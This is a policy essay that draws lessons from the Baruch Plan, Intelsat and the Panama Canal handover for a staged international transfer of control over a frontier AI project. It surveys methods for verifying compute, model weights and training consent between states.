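The United States would have begun by disclosing information that its own scientists thought it should publish anyway. In December 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists had sorted the country's atomic secrets into three classes. It thought publishing the first two would benefit the United States, and wanted to release the first at once and the second eventually. It wanted to keep the third secret until international control existed. For the opening talks, Barnard and colleagues needed some items from the first class, about a third of the second and none of the third. By Kydd's reasoning about costly signals, Moscow would have learned very little about American intentions from these disclosures, because the United States would have given up little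 by making them.

The disclosures still carried some risk. Barnard and colleagues thought the information might shorten a rival's bomb programme by a year or so, or not at all, but they could not be more precise without knowing how far the rival had got.

### Why the bombs came last

Barnard and colleagues assured readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in a "favorable position", because the bombs and the plants would be on its soil. They had not wanted to write about stages, fearing that a schedule would imply distrust of other countries, but their supervising committee insisted. One of its members, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the report to show where Americans would stand if somebody double-crossed them.

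There was also a military reason. The United States had sent much of its wartime army home. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that many officials thought the remaining forces could not defend Europe against a Soviet invasion without the bomb.

The promise to give up the bombs was also vaguer than the public thought. According to the US Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Admiral Turner told Baruch's delegation in August that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy them. General Ridgway thought the United States should dispose of the bombs only after every country had proved its good faith at every stage. Groves estimated that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped.

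No one had also decided who would certify that a stage was complete. General Kenney suggested the UN's Military Staff Committee and saw an advantage in keeping a veto that way, since the committee reported to the Security Council. Baruch, meanwhile, was saying publicly that no country should have a veto over punishment. His adviser Ferdinand Eberstadt proposed a gentler plan for the bombs, in which the United States would first hold them in trust, a UN force would then take them over, and they would finally be destroyed.

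If the process had stopped after the first stage, the United States would have lost some theoretical secrets but kept its bombs, while the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have left partway through after giving up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He thought Moscow held only two cards, the secrecy of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

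Soviet leaders also had reason to worry about how the United States might use information from inspections. Inspectors would have learned where Soviet mines and facilities were, and several American generals favoured a preventive attack while the Soviet Union had no bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic strikes on those facilities.

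### The Soviet Union's opposite order

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counterproposal, which the UN published as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Countries would renounce atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws.

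Gromyko defended this order before the Security Council in February 1947. He objected that the American plan put off the ban indefinitely, because governments would first have to build a large system of control (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He argued that this work would take time even if it went smoothly, and that an early ban would make the other questions easier to settle.

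Each side wanted the other to make its most important concession first. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while American factories went on making bombs.

On 30 December 1946 the UN commission adopted a report based largely on Baruch's proposals. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The talks continued until 1949, and in August of that year the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. By then the American arsenal had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100.

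### Whether a better schedule would have helped

The order of the stages was an obstacle, but a fairer order would probably not have rescued the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's opinion, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up the American ones. Cables from November 1946 show Stalin approving a public call for permanent international control and inspection, but the Wilson Center cautions that this does not mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

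Zaidi and Dafoe consider the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes could each have produced it. They write that by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda, while the Soviet Union mainly wanted propaganda and information about the American programme. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. They think only radically different circumstances could have produced a deal, such as rough parity between the two powers, which would have made it easier to find a bargain with equal sacrifices.

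One lesson of the Baruch Plan for other powerful technologies is that a radical proposal can become official policy with only shallow support. Baruch and his team wanted international control only if it required no substantial American compromise, and they turned against it when Moscow refused their terms. Domestic politics and personal vanity also shaped the offer. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and Baruch changed the consultants' plan partly because he refused to be their "messenger boy".

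The American position on stages also shifted. In December 1945 the State Department drafted a plan in which a new stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes then left key passages about stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow, and had to restore them after Truman objected. A partner could reasonably have wondered which version the next official would honour.

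Many officials also expected the American atomic monopoly to last much longer than it did. Groves had guessed twenty years. A leader that expects to stay ahead sees little reason to share quickly, and by the time it realizes it was wrong, its partners may no longer want what it was offering.

Zaidi and Dafoe stress that the episode is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed it. They also list ways nuclear weapons differ from AI. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, further weapons add little to its security. But they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage, so a leader in AI might never feel that it had enough.

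### Intelsat's temporary majority

Communications satellites were less threatening than nuclear weapons, and the United States quickly found partners for them. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat, an international organisation to own the satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts Intelsat's history in support of a similar design for an AI project.

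Members' votes in Intelsat depended on their expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American figure because of calls to places like Hawaii and Guam. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share would fall as other countries joined, but the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

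The United States needed 12.5% of the votes beyond its own for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it also needed some European support. If there was still no agreement after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

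COMSAT managed the Intelsat system on behalf of all members and hired other companies to develop the technology. Members received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to inventions and technical data. They could also own and run ground stations.

In return for quick agreement on these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them. It had to convene a conference on "definitive" agreements that would give every party some part in making policy. The partners knew roughly when the talks would begin, but the interim agreements did not say how far the American share should fall. With a majority of the votes and its own company running the system, the United States could probably have stalled for years. The talks opened in February 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect four years later.

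| Date | American voting share | Manager of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1964, interim agreements | 60.1%, never to fall below 50.5% | COMSAT |
| February 1973, definitive agreements | At most 40%, however much it used the system | COMSAT, during a transition |
| 1979, end of the transition | At most 40% | Intelsat itself |

The definitive agreements also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside bodies where votes still depended on usage. They set out a procedure for members to establish separate systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

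### Why Washington gave up its majority

According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system alone, and its partners put no substantial pressure on it to share, but it wanted partners for its own reasons. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and a worldwide communications network offered the United States a quick victory in the space race. American officials also wanted to reach developing countries before Moscow did, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that would serve only rich countries. Imposing an American system on the world would have spoiled its propaganda value.

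The United States also needed its partners, because satellites were of little use unless other countries built ground stations or let American companies build them. European governments briefly considered threatening to launch a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology, so they accepted an unequal deal with a promise of better terms.

When the talks on those terms began in 1969, the United States already had most of what it wanted. That year the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The American armed forces had separate satellites, so a smaller vote in Intelsat did not put their communications at risk. Washington had also expected from the start that the definitive agreements would be less favourable to it.

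The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat after control had served its main purpose, but an AI leader would be more tempted to keep control once its system worked.

### The timetable for the canal

The United States controlled the Panama Canal from its opening in 1914. A 1903 treaty had given the United States rights "in perpetuity" over a strip of land on both sides, the Canal Zone, which many Panamanians regarded as a colony. In January 1964 a dispute over flying the Panamanian flag there led to riots in which more than twenty people died. Negotiations followed, and President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, General Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties on 7 September 1977. One set the timetable for transferring the canal, and the other declared it permanently neutral and allowed the United States to defend that neutrality after the transfer.

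| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1979 | The Canal Zone ceased to exist, and Panama took over much of its land, its ports and its railway. A joint commission began running the canal with five Americans and four Panamanians on its board, an American administrator and a Panamanian deputy. |
| 1982 | American police and courts in the former zone closed. |
| 1 January 1990 | A Panamanian became administrator, with an American deputy. The American majority on the board remained. |
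| 31 December 1999 | Panama took full control of the canal, and the last American forces had left. |

The early stages gave Panama territory and income but little power over the canal. The commission was an agency of the American government, which formally appointed all its members, including the Panamanians whom Panama had proposed. American troops guarded the canal until the transfer was complete. The United States could have halted the transfer by force at any time, and Panama could not have prevented it.

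The long schedule did give Panamanians time to learn the work. They gradually took over skilled jobs from Americans, such as piloting ships through the locks, and by 1999 Panama had a trained staff. In the handover of an AI project, engineers from partner countries could likewise work inside the project for years before their governments shared control of it, if the leader's incentives allowed that much time.

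### Four presidents and an invasion

The treaties were unpopular in the United States. The Senate approved each by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than the required two thirds, and added a condition that let the United States use force to reopen the canal if it closed. In September 1979, days before the first stage of the transfer was due, the House of Representatives rejected a version of the law for carrying it out, then passed a revised one.

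Ronald Reagan had campaigned against giving up the canal, but he kept to the timetable for his eight years as president. George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton also kept to it. The fixed timetable helped, because a president who disliked the transfer would have had to break a ratified treaty to stop it. Under a schedule like Intelsat's, a reluctant government could have refused to agree to the next step.

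The most serious threat to the timetable came from a crisis in Panama. General Manuel Noriega had taken power, and Bush refused to accept an administrator from his government. On 20 December 1989, less than two weeks before a Panamanian was due to take over as administrator, American forces invaded and removed Noriega. The transfer went ahead on time, and the Panamanian deputy, Fernando Manfredo, became acting administrator, but the United States had used force to decide which Panamanian government would benefit from the transfer.

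Stopping the transfer would have gained the United States little. The largest tankers and aircraft carriers no longer fitted through the locks, and American ships could use the canal whoever owned it. Keeping it against Panama's will could have put the canal itself at risk. Torrijos announced after the Senate's final vote that his forces would have sabotaged it if the treaty had failed. Such a threat resembles a partner in an AI project holding a kill switch for the shared system.

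The completed transfer of the Panama Canal did not end every argument about its ownership. In his inaugural address in January 2025, President Trump said the United States was taking the canal back, although the 1977 treaties give it no right to do so.

### What the three cases have in common

| | Baruch Plan | Intelsat | Panama Canal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the asset to the United States | Very high, and central to its defence | Commercial and political, with separate satellites for military use | Falling, as the largest ships outgrew the locks |
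| Dependence on partners | Low, since it could make bombs without Soviet help | High, for ground stations and willing users | High, because the canal ran through Panama and was open to sabotage |
| Legal force | None, because the proposal never became a treaty | A binding promise to renegotiate, without final terms | A ratified treaty with dates |
| Did the leader's position improve over time? | Its arsenal grew during the talks, until its monopoly ended in 1949 | The network grew, but other countries gained satellite systems too | Its general power grew, but owning the canal did not become more valuable |
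| Outcome | No transfer | Completed by 1979 | Completed in 1999 |

The United States did not face a steeply rising reward for reneging during the Intelsat and Panama Canal transfers, unlike the leader in the seven-step illustration. Control of Intelsat and of the canal became, if anything, less useful over the years, so the slow pace helped the transfers. The Baruch Plan involved the asset most like a frontier AI project, but it never started, so it provides no evidence about whether a leader would break off halfway.

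Intelsat gave more power to American allies, and the Panama Canal went to a country too small to threaten the United States. Only the Baruch Plan would have required concessions to a rival. A handover to allies may therefore have better precedents than one that includes an adversary.

In both completed cases, the United States also kept a substitute for what it gave up. It had its own military satellites alongside Intelsat, and it retained the right to use and defend the Panama Canal. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would eventually have left it without any atomic bombs. An AI leader might find sharing easier if it could keep a separate military system, but its partners would then have reason to question how much control they had received.

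Physical dependence on partners seems to have helped in both cases. Nobody could move the canal out of Panama, and satellites needed ground stations in other countries. Forethought thinks the United States depends more on allies for advanced AI than it did for satellites. That gives partners a stronger position, at least at the start.

The effect of legal precision is harder to judge. Intelsat's partners had only a promise of further talks, and still obtained most of what they wanted. Fixed dates may have mattered more for the canal because its transfer had to survive twenty years of elections. But the canal was also losing value during those years, and Panama could have damaged it, so the treaty may only partly explain the transfer. Three cases with at least three differences between them are too few to separate these causes.

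Three cases, two of them completed, are also too few to establish how often staged transfers succeed. Even if they were a random sample of all such offers, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 99%. They are not a random sample, because all three are well known and involve the same leading state. Estimating the rate would require a list of every staged transfer that governments seriously considered, including those they abandoned before making an offer.

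## Which steps in an AI handover can be checked and undone

A handover step is worth more to partners if they can confirm it and the leader can't easily reverse it. Confirming who controls a frontier AI project would be harder than it was for the Panama Canal, where any ship's captain could see after 1999 that Panamanians ran it. The leader of an AI project could give partners access to one model while keeping a better one for itself, or train a successor in a building that looks like a warehouse.

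### Nine steps in order of commitment

The table lists nine possible steps, roughly in order of how much the leader commits. The timings are rough estimates based on how each step works.

| Step | What partners could check | How soon cheating would show | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Whether notices match leaks and staff reports | When an incident becomes public, or never | Leader can stop sending them |
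| Safety test results | Whether a repeat test gives the same result on the same model | At the next repeat test | Leader can stop sharing them |
| Inspectors in data centres | Number and location of chips at declared sites | Within hours if the leader bars them; much later if it uses a hidden site | Leader can expel them but cannot erase what they learned |
| Access through the leader's service | Whether the service works, and how well | At once for a cut-off; days or weeks for a weaker model | Leader, at once |
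| Revenue share | Payments and audited accounts | At the next payment or audit | Leader can stop future payments |
| Votes on training and release | Whether the leader follows the result at declared sites | At once for a public release; perhaps after the end of a secret training run | Leader can ignore the vote |
| Compute placed abroad | Whether the chips are there and running | Within a day if the leader disables them | Leader can lock the chips or stop deliveries; host can seize them |
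| Copies of the weights | Whether the copy runs and performs as promised | At the first tests, unless the leader has a better model in secret | Nobody, but the copy becomes outdated |
| Training know-how | Whether partners can train a model without help | When they try, perhaps months later | Nobody |

The first step is close to what governments already do. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two countries had agreed on such a channel in September. But if no notices arrive, partners cannot tell whether nothing has gone wrong or the leader has withheld them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' reports on their own systems do not replace outside checks. A revenue share is much easier to audit, but a leader could pay on time for years and still make every decision alone.

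### Checking that partners get the real model

Most research on AI verification concerns agreements to limit AI, where the worry is that a state will secretly do something forbidden. Partners in a handover would also worry about receiving less than the leader promised. The leader could run the safety tests on one model and deploy another, or serve partners a weaker version than its own officials use.

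Cryptography offers a partial remedy. The leader first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights that would no longer match if the leader changed any of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the leader commits to both the weights and a record of the calculation behind an answer. The partner then asks to see values at positions it chooses, and the leader supplies each with a short proof that it matches the commitment. This lets the partner gain confidence that the answer came from the committed model without seeing the whole model. The partner still cannot tell whether the leader has a better model that was never committed to.

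Even authentic test results may not settle whether a model is safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute judges in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that nuclear inspectors could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it emitted. They note that AI has no comparable measurement that all experts would accept.

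### What inspectors could do now

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four questions. Did the declared computations run as claimed? Do the resulting models have the required properties? Does the declared work account for all the computing at known data centres? Are there hidden data centres? They then describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle answer all four questions if states fully developed it:

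- security features built into the AI chips
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering need little new technology. The first two have precedents in other fields, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission, but their findings may not convince a third country.

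Physical inspection could also start almost at once. The leader would declare its data centres and chips, and inspectors would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this feasible with current technology if governments allow access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as ready to use, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

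A register could follow each new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and inspectors could later compare the register with the chips they find. This should be feasible because very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, three firms make the necessary high-speed memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video tours of data centres as relatively established. It also lists a newer idea, asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips.

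Partners may be reluctant to use a right to inspect. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, notes that states have historically not demanded special inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. It recommends that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. Automatic inspections matter even more in a handover, because the suspect would be the great power on which the partners depend.

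### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips does not show whether they are being used to answer hospital queries or to secretly train a successor model. To find out, partners could use what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The data centre logs all the work its chips do. Partners pick a random sample of the logged tasks, and someone reruns them on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, partners add up the confirmed work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

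Suppose inspectors confirm 97% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips. The unconfirmed 3% equals the work of 3,000 chips running in secret the whole time. Whether that matters depends on how much computing a dangerous or valuable new model needs, and that amount falls as methods improve.

Network taps and power meters would make it harder to falsify the log. A tap records the traffic that the logged work should have produced, and a meter shows whether the chips used more electricity than that work required. Security features inside the chips could give more detail, but partners would have to trust the chipmaker, and the owner might have to replace older chips.

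A simpler method restricts what the chips can do. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but answering a user's question does not. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring, for example, 128 chips closely together and giving the group only a slow connection to everything else. The group could then send out answers but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

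In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research and development, but thought engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in under two years and add it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but expected states to be able to get around the technical layers until much more work had been done.

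Progress since then has mostly been on designs. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specified a network tap for all the cables between a data centre and the outside world, and estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, said that verification methods still vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

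Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues also calculate how many records partners would need to check. If the leader falsifies a fraction *p* of its records and partners check *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are. If one in ten is false, 30 checks give about the same chance. A large diversion of computing power at a declared site would therefore be easy to discover once such a system worked. The tap would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the data centre through the cables, but it would not prevent the work itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk.

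### Data centres that nobody declared

None of these checks help if the leader trains its next model somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as AI needs less computing power. They measure a site's size by the number of H100s (widely used Nvidia AI chips) needed to match its capacity.

A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment large enough for satellites to spot. One program for finding data centres in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller sites. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think partners could not rule out the existence of even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner were actively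 hiding it.

Investigators can use records of chip sales to identify the owners of most frontier AI chips, but not all. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, assuming each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed treaties with fixed limits on training, two at 10²⁷ operations and the others at 10²⁵ and 10²⁴. The hidden site would exceed the two lower limits within three months. A site ten times as large would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁷.

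A leader with a national project would probably need far more chips than that to stay ahead, and they would be harder to hide. But if it had already shared its weights, it might need only a modest secret improvement to regain an advantage.

### How inspections can expose secrets

A leader may have good reasons to refuse inspections even if it intends to keep its promises. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, studies a state, B, that could secretly arm and a rival, A, that wants to prevent it. If B opens its sites, A is more likely to notice any arming, but B also does worse if A attacks, because A has learned where B is vulnerable.

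In this model, B always keeps its sites closed if there is no deal, because A could use what it saw there to attack or to insist on worse terms for B. B is not trying to hide its arming, since A already knows that B will arm.

A deal with inspections has to satisfy two conditions. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch B, and A must not gain too much from what they learn. If the benefits of peace are worth 1 in each round, the second condition requires that

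*W* ≤ 1/(1 − δ) − [λ*N* + (1 − λ)*C* − *k*/δ]

*W* is what A would get by attacking B after inspecting it, and δ is the discount factor. The term in square brackets is what B could get by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm. An attempt reduces B's payoff by *k* and succeeds with probability λ. B's future is worth *N* if the attempt succeeds and *C* if it fails.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so that lasting peace is worth 10 in total. Suppose also that an attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds 20% of the time, *N* is 5 and *C* is 3. B can then secure about 3.3 by breaking the deal, which leaves at most 6.7 for A. If A would get 5 by attacking a closed B, inspections must raise that payoff by no more than 1.7 for the deal to survive. They must also have roughly a 76% chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A deal is impossible if inspectors can reach that 76% chance only by learning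 enough to push *W* above 6.7.

In a handover, the leader would be in B's position. An inspector who counted chips might also see how to sabotage the cooling system or steal the weights. The danger is greater if the partners include a rival, because a rival would gain much more from an attack than an ally would. Inspections are therefore easiest to arrange among states that have the least reason to distrust each other.

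### Daley's argument about better monitoring

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better technology could make this problem worse in AI, even though it might seem to solve the problem by letting partners learn more from less intrusive checks. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance.

The data that partners need for such an agreement can reveal much more than whether the other side is complying. A series of routine reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Better AI makes it easier to draw such conclusions, especially when it combines the reports with satellite images and job advertisements. A rival can also store the data, so a government must consider what future AI systems could extract from it.

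Daley describes a possible cycle in which a government that fears these inferences restricts the data it shares, leaving the other side less sure of its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets and give the first government another reason to restrict its data. He sees a precedent in the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a technical calculation.

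The argument is plausible, but Daley gives no measurements of the effect's size. Better analysis could also let partners reach the same confidence with less data, and he does not show which effect would be larger. His case is strongest for rivals with powerful intelligence services, which could combine the reports with information from many other sources.

Daley also limits his argument to cases where both states want early warning of each other's progress. A leading state that expected its advantage to become permanent would have no reason to accept monitoring. The leader could come to expect this halfway through a handover.

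### Checks that reveal compliance and little else

Daley proposes "filterability" as an answer. A check should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to confirm what the other side collected, kept and passed on.

The tap that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed would convert all traffic in and out of the data centre into hashes, short codes that do not reveal the original data. Partners receive only the hashes, while the leader keeps the data. An optical splitter gives the leader a copy of everything sent to the partners, so it can check that nothing else is leaking. Partners then choose some of the hashes at random, and the leader has to submit the matching data to a sealed facility, which checks the data and reports only whether the work complied. If the leader had altered the data, it would no longer match the hash.

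A separate working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), proposes that each side bring its own computers to the sealed facility and compare the results, so that neither has to trust the other's chips. It also raises the problem of false alarms. A mismatch could come from cheating or from a faulty component, so both sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate one.

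Parts of this approach already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Each could inspect the code for a test before the test ran on their private data, and none had to show its data to the others. The method relies on "confidential computing", a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data secret while the chips process it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not assume it could protect state secrets from the United States or China.

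Another approach limits how much information can leak. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor examines private material inside protected hardware and answers a limited number of questions about it. The paper proves that a dishonest questioner could extract only about 80 bits per session. At that rate, stealing a trillion-byte weights file would take a hundred billion sessions. But 49 bits can identify any square metre of the Earth's surface, so the same limit might still let a rival learn the location of a secret military data centre if the auditor had access to that information.

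These results come from cooperating organisations, or from designs and proofs that rest on stated assumptions. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says this research does not show that a whole system would withstand a hostile state.

### When detection stops deterring

Even reliable checks may not deter a leader whose incentives are changing. Cankaya uses a standard rule from cryptography, under which cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. In the earlier seven-step illustration, completing the handover was worth 100 to the leader, and the gain from reneging started at 20 and doubled every six months.

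Suppose a leader caught cheating loses the 100. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected loss is 50, and the gain from reneging exceeds that after about eight months. Perfect detection would delay that point only to about 14 months. After that, the leader would gain even by reneging openly. Partners could use the warning to protect themselves, but only if they still had the means, such as a copy of the weights.

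### Why copied weights lose their value

The leader can reverse most of the steps that partners can easily check. The main exception is handing over a copy of the weights, but that copy loses value whenever the leader trains a better model.

The effect on the leader's incentives can be small. Suppose a copy cuts the leader's gain from reneging by 50% on the day of the transfer, and this reduction halves every six months as newer models arrive. The reduction would be 25% after six months and about 3% after two years. In the same illustration, the date at which reneging becomes better for the leader than completing the handover changes as follows.

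| Transfer of weights | Month in which reneging starts to pay |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| One copy at the start, which loses value | 15 |
| One copy in month 12, which loses value | 17 |
| A new copy every six months from the start | 17 |
| One copy at the start, if it never lost value | 20 |

The figures are invented, but they weaken the earlier case for making the largest transfer first. If a copy's effect fades, the copy helps more when it arrives shortly before the temptation becomes too strong, although waiting is risky if nobody knows when that will happen. Regular new copies also help, but the leader can refuse to provide more, even though it cannot undo the transfers it has already made.

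How fast a copy loses value depends on what partners want it for. A model that helps doctors read scans will do so just as well next year, but one that protects a country's networks may become useless once the leader has a model that can defeat it. Partners that mainly want economic benefits could therefore accept older copies, while those that fear domination need to stay near the frontier.

Partners could also improve the copy if they had enough compute and knew how to train models. This know-how probably stays useful longer than any particular set of weights, because engineers who understand current methods can develop new ones. But partners would find it hard to tell whether the leader was holding back its latest techniques. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that states are obeying limits on AI research. These target secret projects,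 declared laboratories and chip use, and would not show whether an engineer had explained everything. The most convincing test would be for partners to train a comparable model without the leader's help.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. In a few years, partners might therefore be able to build today's frontier model with much less equipment, but the leader would use the same progress to move further ahead.

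### Compute abroad and joint consent to training

Placing data centres in partner countries could be a step between giving partners access that the leader can easily cancel and giving them a copy of the model weights, which it cannot take back. The host would control the building and its electricity, and could seize the chips if the leader reneged. The leader would still control the software and the supply of new chips. It might be able to erase the weights and lock the machines remotely, but it would lose the use of the machines, so reneging would be more expensive, though still possible.

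This effect can also fade. If half of the project's compute is abroad, the leader can cut the partners' share to a third by doubling what it has at home, without breaking the original promise. The agreement would need to fix the ratio of compute abroad to compute at home, so that new chips at home required matching deliveries abroad. Partners could check this with chip records and inspections, which need little new technology.

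Requiring the partners' consent before the leader trains a new model would address the problem more directly. Four of the eight detailed verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include approval by some authority before training begins. If partners could block or delay the next model, their copies of the current one would stay valuable for longer, and the leader's gain from reneging would grow more slowly.

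The leader could ignore a vote, so consent needs some physical or technical backing. One option is a firmware lock that stops the chips from working unless partners regularly renew a licence. But MIRI warns that current chip security would not stop a well-equipped attacker from extracting a chip's secret key, and a state that owns the chips has plenty of time to try.

Combining the two measures may be more practical. If all the data centres large enough for frontier training were in partner countries, the hosts could enforce their vote by cutting the power. The leader could keep smaller sites at home for running finished models. To train frontier models without the hosts' consent, it would have to gather tens of thousands of chips and build a large new site. Satellites and chip records would have a fair chance of revealing this before the site was ready.

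A leader might find this arrangement almost as hard to accept as handing over the weights. One hostile host could halt the leader's research, and a partner might use its vote to delay the leader while pursuing a secret project of its own. States outside the agreement could also catch up while the members argued. Requiring the consent of a majority of partners would reduce the first two risks, and time limits on each decision would reduce the third.

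Consent to training would not cover every kind of progress either. Daley points out that some models gain new abilities by using more computing power on each answer, without another training run. Partners would also have to detect a forbidden run while it was still under way. If training took 90 days and partners checked the records once a month, they would have two chances to stop it before it finished. If they checked every three months, they might not learn of it until the leader already had the new model.

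## Staged plans for AI and the steps taken so far

Several groups have published plans for international control of advanced AI, some of them in stages. None of the three plans below has a timetable for a leading state to hand over control of its project step by step. The first would halt further progress under joint supervision, the second would give partners votes in an American-led project, and the third would have those partners build a project without the leading state.

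### A treaty to halt progress

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would stop the development of superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

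An appendix describes one way that governments could get there:

1. The American and Chinese heads of state make a joint declaration on responsible AI. They renounce certain uses, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. The two governments open secure channels and notify each other before large training runs. Each year they exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and data centres.
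3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time gained to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world puts their solutions into practice.

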